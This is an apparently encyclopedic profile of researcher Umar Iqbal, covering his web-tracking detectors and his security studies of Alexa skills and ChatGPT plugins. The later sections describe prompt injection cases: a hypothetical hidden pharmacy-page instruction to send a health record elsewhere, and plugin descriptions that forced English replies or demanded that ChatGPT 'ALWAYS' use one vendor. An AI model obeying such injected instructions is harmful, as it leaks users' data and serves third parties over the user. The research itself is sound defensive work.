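# Umar Iqbal: from web tracking research to the security of LLM platforms

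## Career and collaborators

Umar Iqbal is a computer scientist and assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU). His WashU faculty profile, *Umar Iqbal*, lists his current focus as AI system security, web privacy and security, and technology policy. Much of his recent work concerns platforms built around large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that respond to instructions in ordinary language. An LLM platform, such as ChatGPT, also handles memory, accounts and third-party apps. Before working on LLM platforms, he studied the web, and for his doctorate he developed tools that detect and block online tracking. He has done nearly all of this work with collaborators.

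Iqbal's research on web tracking and on the security of LLM platforms centers on third parties, the outside companies and developers whose code or services run on the site or platform a user has chosen.

### Third parties on web pages and LLM platforms

In *Watching the Watchers*, a podcast interview from Iqbal's postdoctoral years, he and Farber discuss cnn.com as an example of third parties on the web. The page that a reader's browser downloads from CNN contains the addresses of scripts, images and frames that belong to other companies. The browser fetches these too and runs the scripts as part of the page. CNN chose to embed an advertising service but cannot see how that service collects and uses the reader's data. In his University of Iowa student profile, *Umar Iqbal*, he compared such embedded parts to "lego-blocks" that websites implicitly trust.

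Some of this code is used for tracking. A tracker is code or a network request that identifies a user to record their activity, often across many sites. The classic method uses a cookie, a small piece of text that a company stores in the browser. In his 2022 guest lecture *The State of Web Privacy*, Iqbal illustrated this with Fox News, the New York Post and CNN. A company embedded on all three sites stores an identifier, such as USER-1, the first time a browser loads something from it. The browser sends that identifier back whenever a later page loads anything from the same company, which lets the company link the visits in its database. Iqbal also showed a measurement of about 8 million websites, 82% of which contained at least one tracker.

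Even when a user blocks cookies, a script can identify the browser by its configuration, such as its fonts, its screen and the way it draws an image. This technique, called browser fingerprinting, stores nothing on the device, so the user has nothing to delete.

An LLM app is a third-party service that an LLM platform can call; OpenAI named its early ones plugins. The developer describes in ordinary language what the service does and what data it needs, and the platform adds that description to the text the LLM processes. When a user's request fits, the LLM writes a call to the service, the platform sends it, and the LLM composes an answer from the reply, which it also receives as text. In Miller's WashU news article, *AI agents prompt redesign of web for security, privacy, reliability*, Iqbal traces a request for a bank balance from the user to the AI, on to the bank's website, back to the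 AI vendor and then to the user. Someone who logs in through an ordinary browser can see the balance without the browser's maker learning it.

An AI agent is a system in which an LLM uses tools and stored data to plan and carry out tasks for a user. In the same article, Iqbal gives the example of an agent that opens a patient's health record, looks up a prescription and orders the drug from a pharmacy's website. Two organisations that never dealt with each other now exchange medical data through the patient's agent. He holds a National Science Foundation CAREER award to rework the web for such uses.

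Agents and LLM apps are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an LLM treats as an instruction. Suppose the pharmacy's page contained a hidden instruction to send the whole health record to another address. An agent without safeguards might comply, because the user's request and the pharmacy's page both reach the LLM as text. The same-origin policy in browsers stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but ordinary language has no such boundary built in.

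### From Pakistan to Iowa

Iqbal earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Pakistan's National University of Computer and Emerging Sciences in 2013. According to his CV, he then worked until 2016 as a solution analyst at LMKT, a Pakistani technology company, and in 2016 as a research assistant to Fareed Zaffar at Lahore University of Management Sciences. That year, Iqbal, Zaffar and Zubair Shafiq co-wrote a paper led by Salman Yousaf on malware in traffic exchanges, services through which websites trade visits. Shafiq supervised Iqbal's doctorate at the University of Iowa from 2016 to 2021.

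Shafiq is by far Iqbal's most frequent co-author, with 13 of the 23 papers that Iqbal lists in *Publications*, from the malware study through the doctoral work to a 2025 survey of web tracking. In their first paper of the doctoral years, published in 2017 with Zhiyun Qian, they measured the filter lists written to counter sites that detect ad blockers and retaliate. Filter lists are hand-maintained rules that specify which web addresses and page elements an ad blocker should block.

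Iqbal's CV lists the dissertation as "Towards a Privacy-Respecting Web", but the university's record titles it *Towards a privacy-preserving web* (Iqbal, 2021). The first half builds systems that block tracking by cookies and by fingerprinting. The second half counters specialist services that help sites get around ad blockers, either by removing those services or by hiding the traces of blocking. Iqbal describes following one procedure throughout, which is to modify a browser so that it records in detail what a page does, measure abuses at scale with that browser, and then train a machine learning system on what the measurements reveal.

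Shafiq moved to the University of California, Davis, before Iqbal had finished, and Iqbal spent 2020–21 there as a visiting student under him.

### Four browser makers

Between 2017 and 2020 Iqbal interned at four companies that make browsers, one each year. The results of some internships are better documented than those of others.

Iqbal was a program manager intern at Microsoft in 2017 and wrote a technical report on whether the Edge browser could block ads and trackers. On the *Open Source* page of his website, he writes that Microsoft joined the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry body that sets advertising standards, "in light of" this evaluation. Microsoft joined that September, but the only sources for the causal claim are his CV and website. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Bing Ads Has Joined the Coalition for Better Ads* (2017) quotes a Microsoft vice president, Rik van der Kooi, on working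 with the industry on standards. Microsoft also faced commercial pressure. MarTech's *Microsoft is newest member of Coalition for Better Ads* reported that Google had said in June that Chrome would start blocking ads that broke the coalition's standards. Iqbal's report may well have played a part, but Microsoft had other reasons to join.

Iqbal's 2018 internship at Brave is better documented. It coincided with work on AdGraph, a machine learning system that detects ads and trackers from the way a page loads. *AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) lists him at both Iowa and Brave. Brave announced the research and said the team was looking at deploying the techniques over time. The browser now contains a successor called PageGraph.

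Iqbal was a privacy, networking and security intern at Mozilla in 2019, and gave a talk there that year on detecting fingerprinting with machine learning. *Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (Iqbal, Englehardt and Shafiq, 2020) presented FP-Inspector, which detects fingerprinting scripts. Steven Englehardt was then at Mozilla. FP-Inspector's static analysis parses a script's source code into a tree of its grammatical parts, so it covers routines that don't run during an automated visit, such as those that wait for a click. Its dynamic analysis runs the script in a modified browser and records which browser functions it calls, which helps when the script's author has scrambled the source. A separate classifier handles each kind of evidence, and the system combines their output.

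FP-Inspector's reported accuracy is 99.9%, but high accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds because most scripts do not fingerprint anyone. The comparison with earlier hand-written rules is more informative, as FP-Inspector found 26% more fingerprinting scripts than they did. When the researchers ran it on the 100,000 most popular websites, it detected fingerprinting on 10.18% of them, and on more than a quarter of the top 10,000. Restricting only the scripts it flagged also halved the damage to websites that are particularly prone to breaking.

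Iqbal told Farber that he had privately sent filter list maintainers the roughly 2,000 domains that served this code, along with the evidence. He said that EasyPrivacy, a list many ad blockers use, created a fingerprinting category as a result. He also writes on his CV and website that Firefox is re-evaluating several browser functions that FP-Inspector flagged, though this does not mean that Firefox has changed them.

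Iqbal's work with Apple has the most public documentation because WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, is developed in the open. In *We should resurrect the older patch that collects some statistics*, Iqbal (2020) proposed reviving code that counts the browser functions a website uses. One reviewer, Brent Fulgham, objected to switching it on for everyone because it could slow the browser down. Iqbal answered that a setting controlled the feature and left it off by default. The patch went into WebKit on 24 June 2020. In *JS API access capture and their linking with executing scripts*, a second patch that he was still revising in August, Iqbal (2020) proposed linking each function call to the script that made it. His CV presents this as work on Safari's tracking protection, which is fair if read narrowly, since the code helps engineers observe fingerprinting but does not itself block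 it.

Englehardt kept working with Iqbal after the internship. They have co-written five papers, all on web tracking. One presents WebGraph, a system built to withstand trackers that try to evade AdGraph. Englehardt had moved to DuckDuckGo by the time of that paper.

### Seattle and St. Louis

Iqbal was a postdoctoral scholar at the University of Washington from 2021 to 2023. His CV lists Franziska Roesner as his adviser. Tadayoshi Kohno, who co-directed the university's security and privacy lab, was a regular co-author but not his adviser of record. Kohno left the University of Washington in 2025 and appears in Georgetown University's faculty directory.

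A Computing Innovation Fellowship paid for the position. The programme funded two-year research posts in computing after the pandemic had disrupted academic hiring. The Computing Research Association's *Announcing the 2021 Computing Innovation Fellows* lists Roesner as Iqbal's mentor and reports that 69 fellows were chosen from 238 applications.

His research broadened in these years. With Roesner, Kohno and the doctoral student Christina Yeung, he studied online advertising in Ukraine and Russia during the 2022 invasion, and gender bias in a wearable device that analyses its owner's tone of voice. With Roesner, Shafiq and others, he studied how Amazon uses what people say to Alexa. The Alexa study brought him his best-known honours. It won the best paper award at the 2023 ACM Internet Measurement Conference, and UC Irvine (2023) identified him as the lead author of a team from several universities.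 The next year it was runner-up for the Caspar Bowden Award, an annual prize for research in privacy-enhancing technologies (WashU, *Iqbal earns runner-up in privacy tech award*, 2024).

In the interview with Farber, Iqbal also said he wanted to protect users of emerging technologies before attacks became common, partly because data such as biometrics is hard to take back once it has spread, and partly because a young technology is easier to redesign. He did not mention chatbots, but ChatGPT's plugins, which he examined next with Kohno and Roesner, fitted the description. Kohno and Roesner had long been thinking about the problem. Roesner's dissertation, *Security and Privacy from Untrusted Applications in Modern and Emerging Client Platforms* (2014), which Kohno supervised, dealt with untrusted apps on earlier devices.

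Iqbal joined WashU in the fall of 2023. His main collaborators there on LLM platforms have been Ning Zhang, a colleague in the department, and Yuhao Wu, a doctoral student he co-advised. Wu is first author of the group's three joint papers, which cover data collection by LLM apps, permissions for AI agents, and IsolateGPT, a design that isolates apps from one another. Roesner and Kohno co-authored the last two. Wu graduated in spring 2025 and, according to WashU, went to Palo Alto Networks as a security researcher.

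Iqbal has continued to work on web tracking. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on the subject and its open problems, and its 14 authors include Iqbal, Shafiq, Englehardt and Roesner.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, one of two 2026 papers that look at AI services from the user's side, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery studied the machine-written answers that Google places above its search results. They found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims they checked. About 4.1% of the claims conflicted with the cited page. The other 7.0% had no counterpart in the text the researchers' software could retrieve, so the software may have missed support for some of them. The researchers issued 55,393 trending queries from the United States over 40 days in March and April. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries but 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

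*PromptPET* (2026), by Yang, Iqbal, Olivia Figueira and Athina Markopoulou, describes a tool that disguises sensitive parts of a prompt on the user's device before a chatbot's provider can build a profile from them. Removing names and addresses is not enough, because a request for a nearby therapist still reveals something about the user's health. The tool can delete, generalise or replace a detail, or add plausible decoys alongside it and then filter their effects out of the reply. An LLM refines the rules for choosing among these actions by trial and error. In tests on individual prompts, the system matched the best trade-off between privacy and usefulness that any single action achieved, and gave 3.3 times more privacy per unit of lost usefulness than hand-written rules and simple prompting. A provider that compared many prompts from one account might spot contradictions and work out which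 details were real, a problem the researchers leave for later work.

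## Detecting web trackers: AdGraph and WebGraph

Most ad blockers rely on filter lists. Volunteers often write the rules in response to user complaints, and trackers can easily evade them, for example by moving their code to a domain the rules don't name. Maintainers then add a rule for the new domain but seldom delete the old rule. Vekaria and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of the rules in EasyList, one of the most widely used lists, never block anything. In the AdGraph paper, Iqbal and colleagues also noted that many languages and regions, most notably in Africa, had no list of their own.

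Websites that retaliate against ad blockers either ask visitors to turn the blocker off or lock them out. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019) describes this as the makings of an "adblock war". Iqbal's 2017 study, *The Ad Wars*, examined the lists that counter such sites. *WebGraph* (Siby, Iqbal and colleagues, 2022) cites it for the finding that lists can take up to three months to catch up with newly discovered ads and trackers.

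### How AdGraph works

AdGraph, the main system from Iqbal's doctorate, classifies a request using both its address and the events on the page that led to it. To record those events, the researchers modified Chromium, the open-source browser that underlies Chrome, Edge and Brave. They changed the parts that build the page and run scripts so that the browser could trace each page change and each request to the script responsible.

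A browser extension would have been much easier to distribute, but scripts can hide their identity from an extension. Recall, the share of ads and trackers that the system catches, dropped by 16% when the researchers limited the system to the information available to extensions.

The modified browser stores its record as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. There are four types of node:

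- HTML nodes represent the elements of the page, such as paragraphs and images.
- Script nodes represent pieces of code that run on the page.
- Network nodes represent the resources that the browser requests.
- A single parser node represents the part of the browser that reads the page's original HTML. It separates what came with the page from what scripts added later.

The graph has three types of edges. Structural edges connect each element to the elements it contains or sits beside. Modification edges lead from a script or the parser to each element it creates, changes or removes. Network edges lead to each requested resource from whatever caused the request.

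Suppose an advertising company's script adds an invisible image to a news page, and the image comes from a third company's server. AdGraph's graph links the script to the image and the image to the request that fetches it. A filter list rule would usually check only the image's address.

AdGraph then computes 64 features of each request. Structural features describe its place in the graph, such as how well connected the neighbouring nodes are and whether a script inserted the element behind the request. Content features describe the request itself, such as the length of its URL, whether the URL contains a word like "banner", and whether the request goes to a third party. That last feature was very useful because more than 90% of the ads in the researchers' data came from third-party domains.

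AdGraph classifies each request with a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that each test the request's features in sequence. Each tree learns from a different random sample of labelled examples and considers a random subset of the features at each step, which makes the trees less likely to share the same mistakes. The forest then takes the majority vote. AdGraph does all this before the request leaves the browser, so a tracker that it blocks receives no information about the visit. Despite the extra computation, 42% of sites loaded faster in AdGraph than in unmodified Chromium, because AdGraph had less to download.

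### Testing AdGraph against filter lists

The researchers tried to load the homepages of the 10,000 most popular websites and succeeded with 8,998. These pages requested 540,341 URLs. The researchers labeled a URL as an ad or tracker if it matched any of eight filter lists, as the lists stood in November 2018. They trained AdGraph on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth.

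AdGraph agreed with the lists on 95.33% of URLs. The lists had marked only 104,871 of them, however, so a classifier that never blocked anything would have scored about 80.6%. AdGraph caught 90,792 of the marked URLs, a recall of 86.6%, and missed about 14,000. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that the lists had also marked, was 89.1%. That works out at roughly 11,000 blocked requests that the lists considered harmless. (Brave's page about the project gives an accuracy of 97.7%, under a different title for the work. The figures here are those of the published paper.)

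Accuracy was higher for images (98.95%) than for scripts (90.52%). The researchers suggested that errors in the lists might explain the difference, since volunteers notice a banner more readily than an invisible script. AdGraph caught 88.3% of the items labelled as ads or trackers in both groups, but these made up only about 6% of images, against 41% of scripts, so the missed items lowered accuracy less for images. This accounts for part of the gap. AdGraph also produced far more false positives on scripts, and the quality of the labels affects that count.

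The researchers examined a sample of the disagreements by hand to see whether AdGraph or the lists were right. Where AdGraph blocked an image that the lists allowed, AdGraph was right 46.8% of the time. One such image was a single invisible pixel on cbs.com with a tracking identifier in its URL. For scripts the figure was only 11%, although another 22% mixed tracking with useful functions and had no correct yes-or-no label. Where the lists blocked something that AdGraph allowed, AdGraph was right about 28% of the time for images and 22% for scripts.

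The researchers concluded that AdGraph's true accuracy was above 95.33%. That is plausible, but they checked only the cases where AdGraph disagreed with the filter lists. A classifier that learns from filter lists will also learn some of their mistakes, and this check misses those because the classifier and the lists agree.

Rieder, Raschke and colleagues (2026), in *After Decades of Web Tracker Detection, What's Next?*, raise a similar objection to much of the field. If researchers define a tracker as whatever a filter list contains, a detector scores well by rediscovering what the lists already cover, and a tracker on no list counts as harmless. They also compared the lists that researchers use with a definition of tracking. Three of AdGraph's eight lists had no clear connection to it, including one that removes anti-adblock warnings and one for general-purpose blocking. Those three supplied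 only about 5% of the rules, and AdGraph was meant to catch ads as well as trackers, so the effect on its score was probably small, and the circular definition is the more serious problem.

Blockers can also break websites. Two reviewers independently tried 110 popular sites with AdGraph and with Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, loaded with the same eight filter lists. AdGraph had a noticeable effect on 15.0% of sites, against 11.4% for the lists. It had a major effect, meaning that visitors could not do what they came for, on 5.9%, against 6.4%. The difference in major effects is half a site, after averaging the two reviewers' scores. The reviewers counted crashes separately, and if crashes are included as major effects, the lists affected half a site fewer than AdGraph. On this evidence, AdGraph was about as safe to use as filter lists but caused minor problems somewhat more often.

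### Evading AdGraph

Brave's summary of the project described AdGraph as "fairly robust" against publishers and advertisers who disguise their content. The published paper's reason was that a tracker would find it harder to pass as part of the website than to change the length of its URL. WebGraph began as a test of such claims. Sandra Siby of EPFL, a Swiss university, led the work, partly during an internship at Mozilla, and Iqbal is the second of its five authors. He had also co-written a 2021 paper, led by Shitong Zhu, on evading ad blockers that use machine learning.

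Siby and colleagues assumed a tracker that can change its own domain names and the parameters at the end of its URLs, but cannot tamper with the classifier's training data. In the first attack, the tracker made random changes without help from the website, and 8.72% of roughly 692,000 altered URLs now passed as harmless. In the second attack, the website let the tracker use one of the site's subdomains, and the success rate rose to 96.62%. On about half of the pages, every altered URL passed as harmless.

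The second attack only requires a site's owner to add one record to the domain name system, the internet's address directory. The owner of news.com, for example, can make metrics.news.com lead to a tracker's server, and the browser then treats the tracker as part of news.com. This technique, called CNAME cloaking, was already used on about a tenth of the 10,000 most popular websites in 2020, so AdGraph underestimated how easily a tracker could pass as the site.

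AdGraph's three most important features were the length of the URL, whether it belonged to a subdomain of the site, and whether it led to a third party. A tracker can change all three and still collect the same data, and cloaking alone reverses the last two.

The team attacked a reconstruction of AdGraph rather than the original. The reconstruction ran in Firefox, classified requests after the page had loaded, and reached 92.33% accuracy on a different sample of sites. Evasion rates might therefore differ for the original Chromium version, but it relies on the same kind of URL features and should share the weakness.

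### What WebGraph records instead

WebGraph does not need URL features because it follows the movement of identifiers. A company that tracks people across sites with cookies has to store an identifier in the browser and send it to any partner it wants to match records with. This behaviour is harder to change than a URL because the partners have to change too.

In cookie syncing, trackers link their identifiers for the same browser. For example, a page might load an image from a tracker that has already labeled the browser user1. The tracker redirects the browser to a second tracker and includes user1 in the new address. The second tracker sets its own cookie, userA, and can now record that user1 and userA identify the same browser. AdGraph's graph contains neither the redirect nor the cookies. WebGraph adds nodes for stored values, edges for redirects, and edges between requests that share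 a stored value, even if the value is scrambled in certain ways in one of them.

The information-flow features come from these additions and count, for example, how many values a resource stores, how many redirects led to it and how many of its ancestors in the graph shared an identifier. In the team's crawl of 10,000 sites, ads and trackers received a cookie value in a request URL 589,218 times, compared with 89,564 times for everything else.

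The table gives the results of Siby and colleagues for both systems, with and without content features.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph, all features | 92.33% | 88.91% | 92.14% |
| AdGraph, no content features | 80.22% | 71.85% | 82.44% |
| WebGraph, all features | 94.32% | 92.24% | 94.14% |
| WebGraph, no content features | 86.93% | 80.57% | 90.01% |

Against WebGraph without content features, the success rate of the URL attack fell from 96.62% to 8.34%. Some attacks still succeeded because URLs often contain identifiers, and a tracker that alters the URL can break a connection WebGraph would have followed.

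The paper calls WebGraph's accuracy comparable to AdGraph's, which is generous for the version that resists the attack. That version makes about 70% more errors than AdGraph with all its features. Nearly one in five of the requests it flags is harmless according to the filter lists, compared with one in nine for AdGraph. Still, removing the content features from AdGraph lowers its accuracy by 12 percentage points, and WebGraph recovers more than half of that loss.

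The 8.34% applies only to changes in URLs. The team also tried a stronger attack, in which the tracker could query WebGraph without limit and rearrange its own part of the page. On 100 fairly small pages, the tracker disguised an average of 52% of its resources when it could enlarge the graph by up to a fifth. The changes often made other resources look like trackers, and the tracker succeeded completely without this side effect on only 13 pages. The most effective changes hid or rerouted identifiers. A tracker could do this by encrypting an identifier before sharing it, but its partners would also have to adapt their systems.

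Unlike AdGraph, WebGraph also cannot block a request as the page loads, because it analyses pages after they have finished loading. It is intended for writing and updating filter lists. Seven machines could process 10,000 sites in about 17 hours, fast enough to update the lists daily. A tracker that changed its pages more than once a day could still evade them.

### Detecting fingerprinting

Neither AdGraph nor WebGraph was designed to detect browser fingerprinting. AdGraph missed a common fingerprinting script on one site, probably because the script came from a content delivery network that mostly carries harmless code. FP-Inspector avoids this problem by analyzing the script itself. Iqbal and colleagues first trained it on labels produced by hand-written rules. They then retrained it three times, checking by hand where it disagreed with the labels and correcting the labels when it was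 right. The final detector had a precision of 93.1% and a recall of 93.8%.

### Adoption and the current state of tracking

AdGraph's clearest practical legacy is PageGraph, its successor in Brave, which records more kinds of page behaviour and identifies more reliably which script was responsible. According to the survey by Vekaria and colleagues, Brave uses PageGraph to judge scripts by what they do when they run as well as by where they come from. Brave still maintains a curated blocklist, which PageGraph supplements. The researchers also released AdGraph's code, as a patch to Chromium 69, for others to use on different problems.

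Few other detectors have reached ordinary users. Rieder and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of tracker detectors and found that both simple and complex designs had scored 80% or higher for years. The field has no shared benchmark, and almost every team collects its own data, so a detector that scores 95% in one paper isn't necessarily better than one that scores 93% in another. No one knows how often trackers would evade these detectors in practice, because so few are in use. WebGraph was among the first detector studies to include a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker can do. Most studies since 2022 lack one.

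AdGraph and WebGraph were also tested on a web that has since changed. The current version of the survey by Vekaria and colleagues, which covers 255 papers, reports that 92% of web pages contain at least one third-party tracker. Safari now blocks third-party cookies by default, and Firefox partitions them, which gives a tracker a separate cookie on each site. Trackers have responded by storing identifiers in cookies that belong to the website itself. Nearly 90% of websites now have such tracking cookies, and third-party scripts set 96% of these cookies. Iqbal has worked with Shafiq and others on defenses against several newer tracking methods. Khaleesi, which he led, detects trackers from chains of redirects, CookieGraph identifies tracking cookies among a site's own cookies, and PURL removes identifiers from links.

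All these systems rely on observing tracking in the browser, which is why the survey identifies server-side tracking as a growing problem. In server-side tracking, the browser sends data to the website's own server, which passes it to the tracking company outside the browser. Google, Meta and TikTok already offer tools for this. WebGraph could still detect an identifier being sent to the website, but not what the website did with it afterwards.

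Chrome has been slower than its rivals to restrict tracking. In 2024 Google abandoned its plan to phase out third-party cookies, and by late 2025 it had given up most of Privacy Sandbox, its set of proposed replacements. Chrome's new rules also limited how extensions can block requests, so uBlock Origin, the most widely used community blocker, left the Chrome Web Store in 2025.

The survey also predicts that tracking will spread to AI products. Some AI platforms already embed trackers, and ChatGPT has introduced ads. An assistant that browses the web for someone can link that person's account to their conversations and the sites they visit, which trackers on ordinary web pages could rarely do.

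## Studying third-party apps on Alexa and ChatGPT

Iqbal's work on trackers depended on browsers that he and his collaborators could modify to record what a page did. This method doesn't work on smart speakers and chatbots, because most of a user's data passes through the vendor's servers, where outside researchers can't observe it. His studies of these platforms therefore rely on other evidence, such as the ads a user sees afterwards or the documents in which developers describe their apps.

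### The Amazon Echo study

Amazon's Echo speakers run Alexa, a voice assistant that outside developers can extend with apps called skills. As a postdoc, Iqbal led *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether talking to an Echo changes the ads a person sees on the web.

The researchers set up ten Amazon accounts, each with its own Echo and IP address. Nine belonged to simulated users, or personas, each with a single interest such as fashion, dating or pets. For each persona, software installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and played sample commands to the Echo in a synthetic voice. The tenth was a control, with no skills and no conversations.

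A router recorded which servers each Echo contacted. The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could see where data went but not what it contained. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and the other four failed to load. Only 31 skills contacted third parties. The researchers used filter lists to identify some of these third parties as advertising and tracking services. Because Amazon relays almost everything between the user and the skill, the researchers could learn little from the traffic about what happened to the data next.

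The researchers looked for its effects in ad auctions. Many websites sell ad space through header bidding, in which the visitor's browser collects the bids, so anyone who controls the browser can read them. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about. The researchers logged a browser in to each persona's Amazon account and sent all ten browsers to the same 200 websites at the same time. They did this 6 times after installing the skills and 25 times after talking to them.

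Installing skills made no discernible difference to the bids. After the conversations, bids for six of the nine personas were significantly higher than for the control. The median bid for the pets persona was about five times the control's.

The most widely reported figure, that advertisers bid up to 30 times more, comes from comparing the highest bids for the health and fitness persona with the control's average. That persona's median bid was less than twice the control's, and the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant.

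Amazon's own records provided more direct evidence of profiling. The researchers asked Amazon for the data it held on each account, and after the conversations the fashion persona's file listed fashion, beauty and video entertainment as advertising interests. However, Amazon returned interests for only three personas, and some were puzzling, such as DIY tools for the health and fitness persona. The ads added little evidence. The researchers examined 334 of the 20,210 ads by hand and found four products with an apparent link to a persona's skills, including a dehumidifier and a vacuum cleaner.

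It is less certain whether Amazon shared what it learned. The researchers found 41 advertisers that synced cookies with Amazon, and these advertisers synced with 247 other third parties. Amazon's partners outbid other advertisers for most personas, but their average bid was also about three times that of other advertisers for the control, which had no Echo conversations to share. The researchers concluded that Amazon played a crucial and possibly sole part in the targeting, but they could not tell whether skills contributed.

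After the preprint appeared in April 2022, Amazon confirmed to The Verge the study's central finding about ads, that it used Alexa interactions to choose them. If a customer orders paper towels through Alexa, its spokesperson Lauren Raemhild said, "the record of that purchase" may inform the ads they see. Raemhild also called the study's conclusions inaccurate inferences and speculation, and denied that Amazon was in the business of selling personal information, Riddick reported in Digital Trends. A federal class action based on the study followed in June, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022).

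The study examined records of which skills people installed and used, though news reports often called this information "voice data". The researchers noted that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings to target ads. They had found no mention of ad targeting based on Echo use in Amazon's Alexa policies, but after the preprint, Amazon added one to its Alexa Privacy Hub and FAQ. Skill developers disclosed even less. Only 188 of the 450 skills had a working link to a privacy policy, and 129 of those policies mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon.

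### How a description steers ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) analysed them between 6 June and 31 July, just before Iqbal moved to WashU. They released the resulting paper, *LLM Platform Security*, as a preprint that September and published it at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, in 2024.

A plugin had a manifest and a specification. The manifest contained its name and two descriptions, one for users and one for the LLM. The specification listed the requests that the developer's server accepted and the data each one needed. Kayak, a travel search company, described its plugin to the LLM as a way to search for flights, places to stay and rental cars. Its specification included a field for a flight's departure location.

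If a user who had enabled the plugin asked for a flight to Lisbon, the LLM relied on the developer's description to decide whether to call Kayak and what data to enter in each field. Software normally defines its functions in a programming language, which leaves little room for interpretation, but a description in ordinary English can be vague or contain commands. Tira, an online shop, told users that it sold beauty products but left this out of the description for the LLM. ChatGPT then sent it requests for groceries.

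### A taxonomy of attacks

The researchers built a taxonomy of attacks. They started with attacks known from the web, mobile phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that a user, a plugin or the platform could carry out. They then looked for new ones using attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. They did not assume that any party could trust another, partly because an outsider might hack even an honest developer's server.

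The taxonomy contains 16 goals, grouped by the two parties involved:

- **Plugin and user:** A plugin might steal a user's login details or collect more data than it needs. A user might flood a plugin's server with requests.
- **Plugin and platform:** A plugin might take control of how the LLM behaves. The platform might copy a plugin's data or answer requests meant for the plugin itself.
- **Plugin and plugin:** One plugin might intercept requests meant for another, or every request on some topic.

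The researchers checked these ideas against 268 plugins from OpenAI's store, plus a few later ones. They read each plugin's manifest and specification, and if the plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised the taxonomy whenever they found a new possible attack or learned that one they had imagined would not work. They did not submit a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review process, because real users might have installed it.

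AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, could influence a conversation without the LLM calling it. Its developer had included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but when the researchers enabled AMZPRO and asked in Urdu for a description of some shoes, ChatGPT answered in English and continued to do so for the rest of the session. The developer may simply have wanted English product listings, but a malicious developer could use the same method to make the LLM ask for sensitive information or mislead the user.

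In one example of competition between plugins, Expedia wrote in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should "ALWAYS" use it for "ANY" travel query. The researchers enabled it alongside plugins from two other travel companies, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT sent the requests to Expedia without asking which company they preferred. This is weaker evidence than the AMZPRO test because the researchers reported no comparison with the instruction removed, so ChatGPT might have chosen Expedia anyway.

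The table shows how many plugins Iqbal and colleagues found capable of behaviour that could serve some of these goals.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's machine | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's account | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Harvest user data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the LLM platform | 6 |
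| Plugin and plugin | Hijack another plugin's requests | 12 |
| Plugin and plugin | Hijack requests on a topic | 14 |

The counts measure a capability for risky behaviour and do not show that any developer was malicious. Some of the risk came from what users wanted a plugin to do. ChatSSHPlug, for example, let people manage a remote server through ChatGPT and asked them for the server's password or private key. A dishonest developer, or a hacker who broke into the developer's systems, could use these to take over the server. Other risks may have come from bugs or careless wording.

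### OpenAI's reply and the researchers' recommendations

The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI thanked them but said it had determined that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI's response also did not address much of the study, because the largest counts in the table are for harm to users, not to the platform. The researchers contacted the plugin developers too, and learned that at least one had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix but had not fixed.

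The researchers drew on how browsers and phones handle untrusted code for their recommendations. Plugin developers ran their plugins on their own servers and could change them after OpenAI's review, so the researchers suggested that platforms host the code themselves, as established web and mobile platforms do, and review each update. They also proposed a permission model like those on phones to control which data and functions a plugin could access.

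Their third proposal was execution isolation, or running each app in a separate environment. ChatGPT put all enabled plugins into one conversation, which made them easy to combine but exposed a user's interactions with one plugin to the others. Browsers already keep websites in separate processes and let them exchange messages through a defined channel. The researchers argued that LLM platforms could do the same, and Iqbal's group later built IsolateGPT on this principle.

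Written rules alone would be hard to enforce. The developer of Magic, an assistant plugin, had told ChatGPT it did not need to ask for a user's name or email address. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health details, then asked it to arrange a trip through Magic. ChatGPT sent all of these details to the plugin, so the user's data left the platform even though ChatGPT had arguably followed the instruction by not asking for it.

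### Data collection by custom GPTs

OpenAI soon replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone can create without programming. It stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and let existing ones continue until 9 April. OpenAI explained that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had previously said plugins lacked product-market fit.

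GPTs retain much of the design of plugins. They can connect to outside services through Actions, which are structured similarly to plugins. One GPT can contain several Actions, and the same Action can appear in many GPTs, much as many websites embed the same third-party scripts.

In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) measured what data Actions request. The WashU team collected about 119,000 GPTs in May 2024, mostly through third-party directories. Only 4.6% had Actions. The team found 4,592 Actions in total, about 83% of which came from someone other than the GPT's creator.

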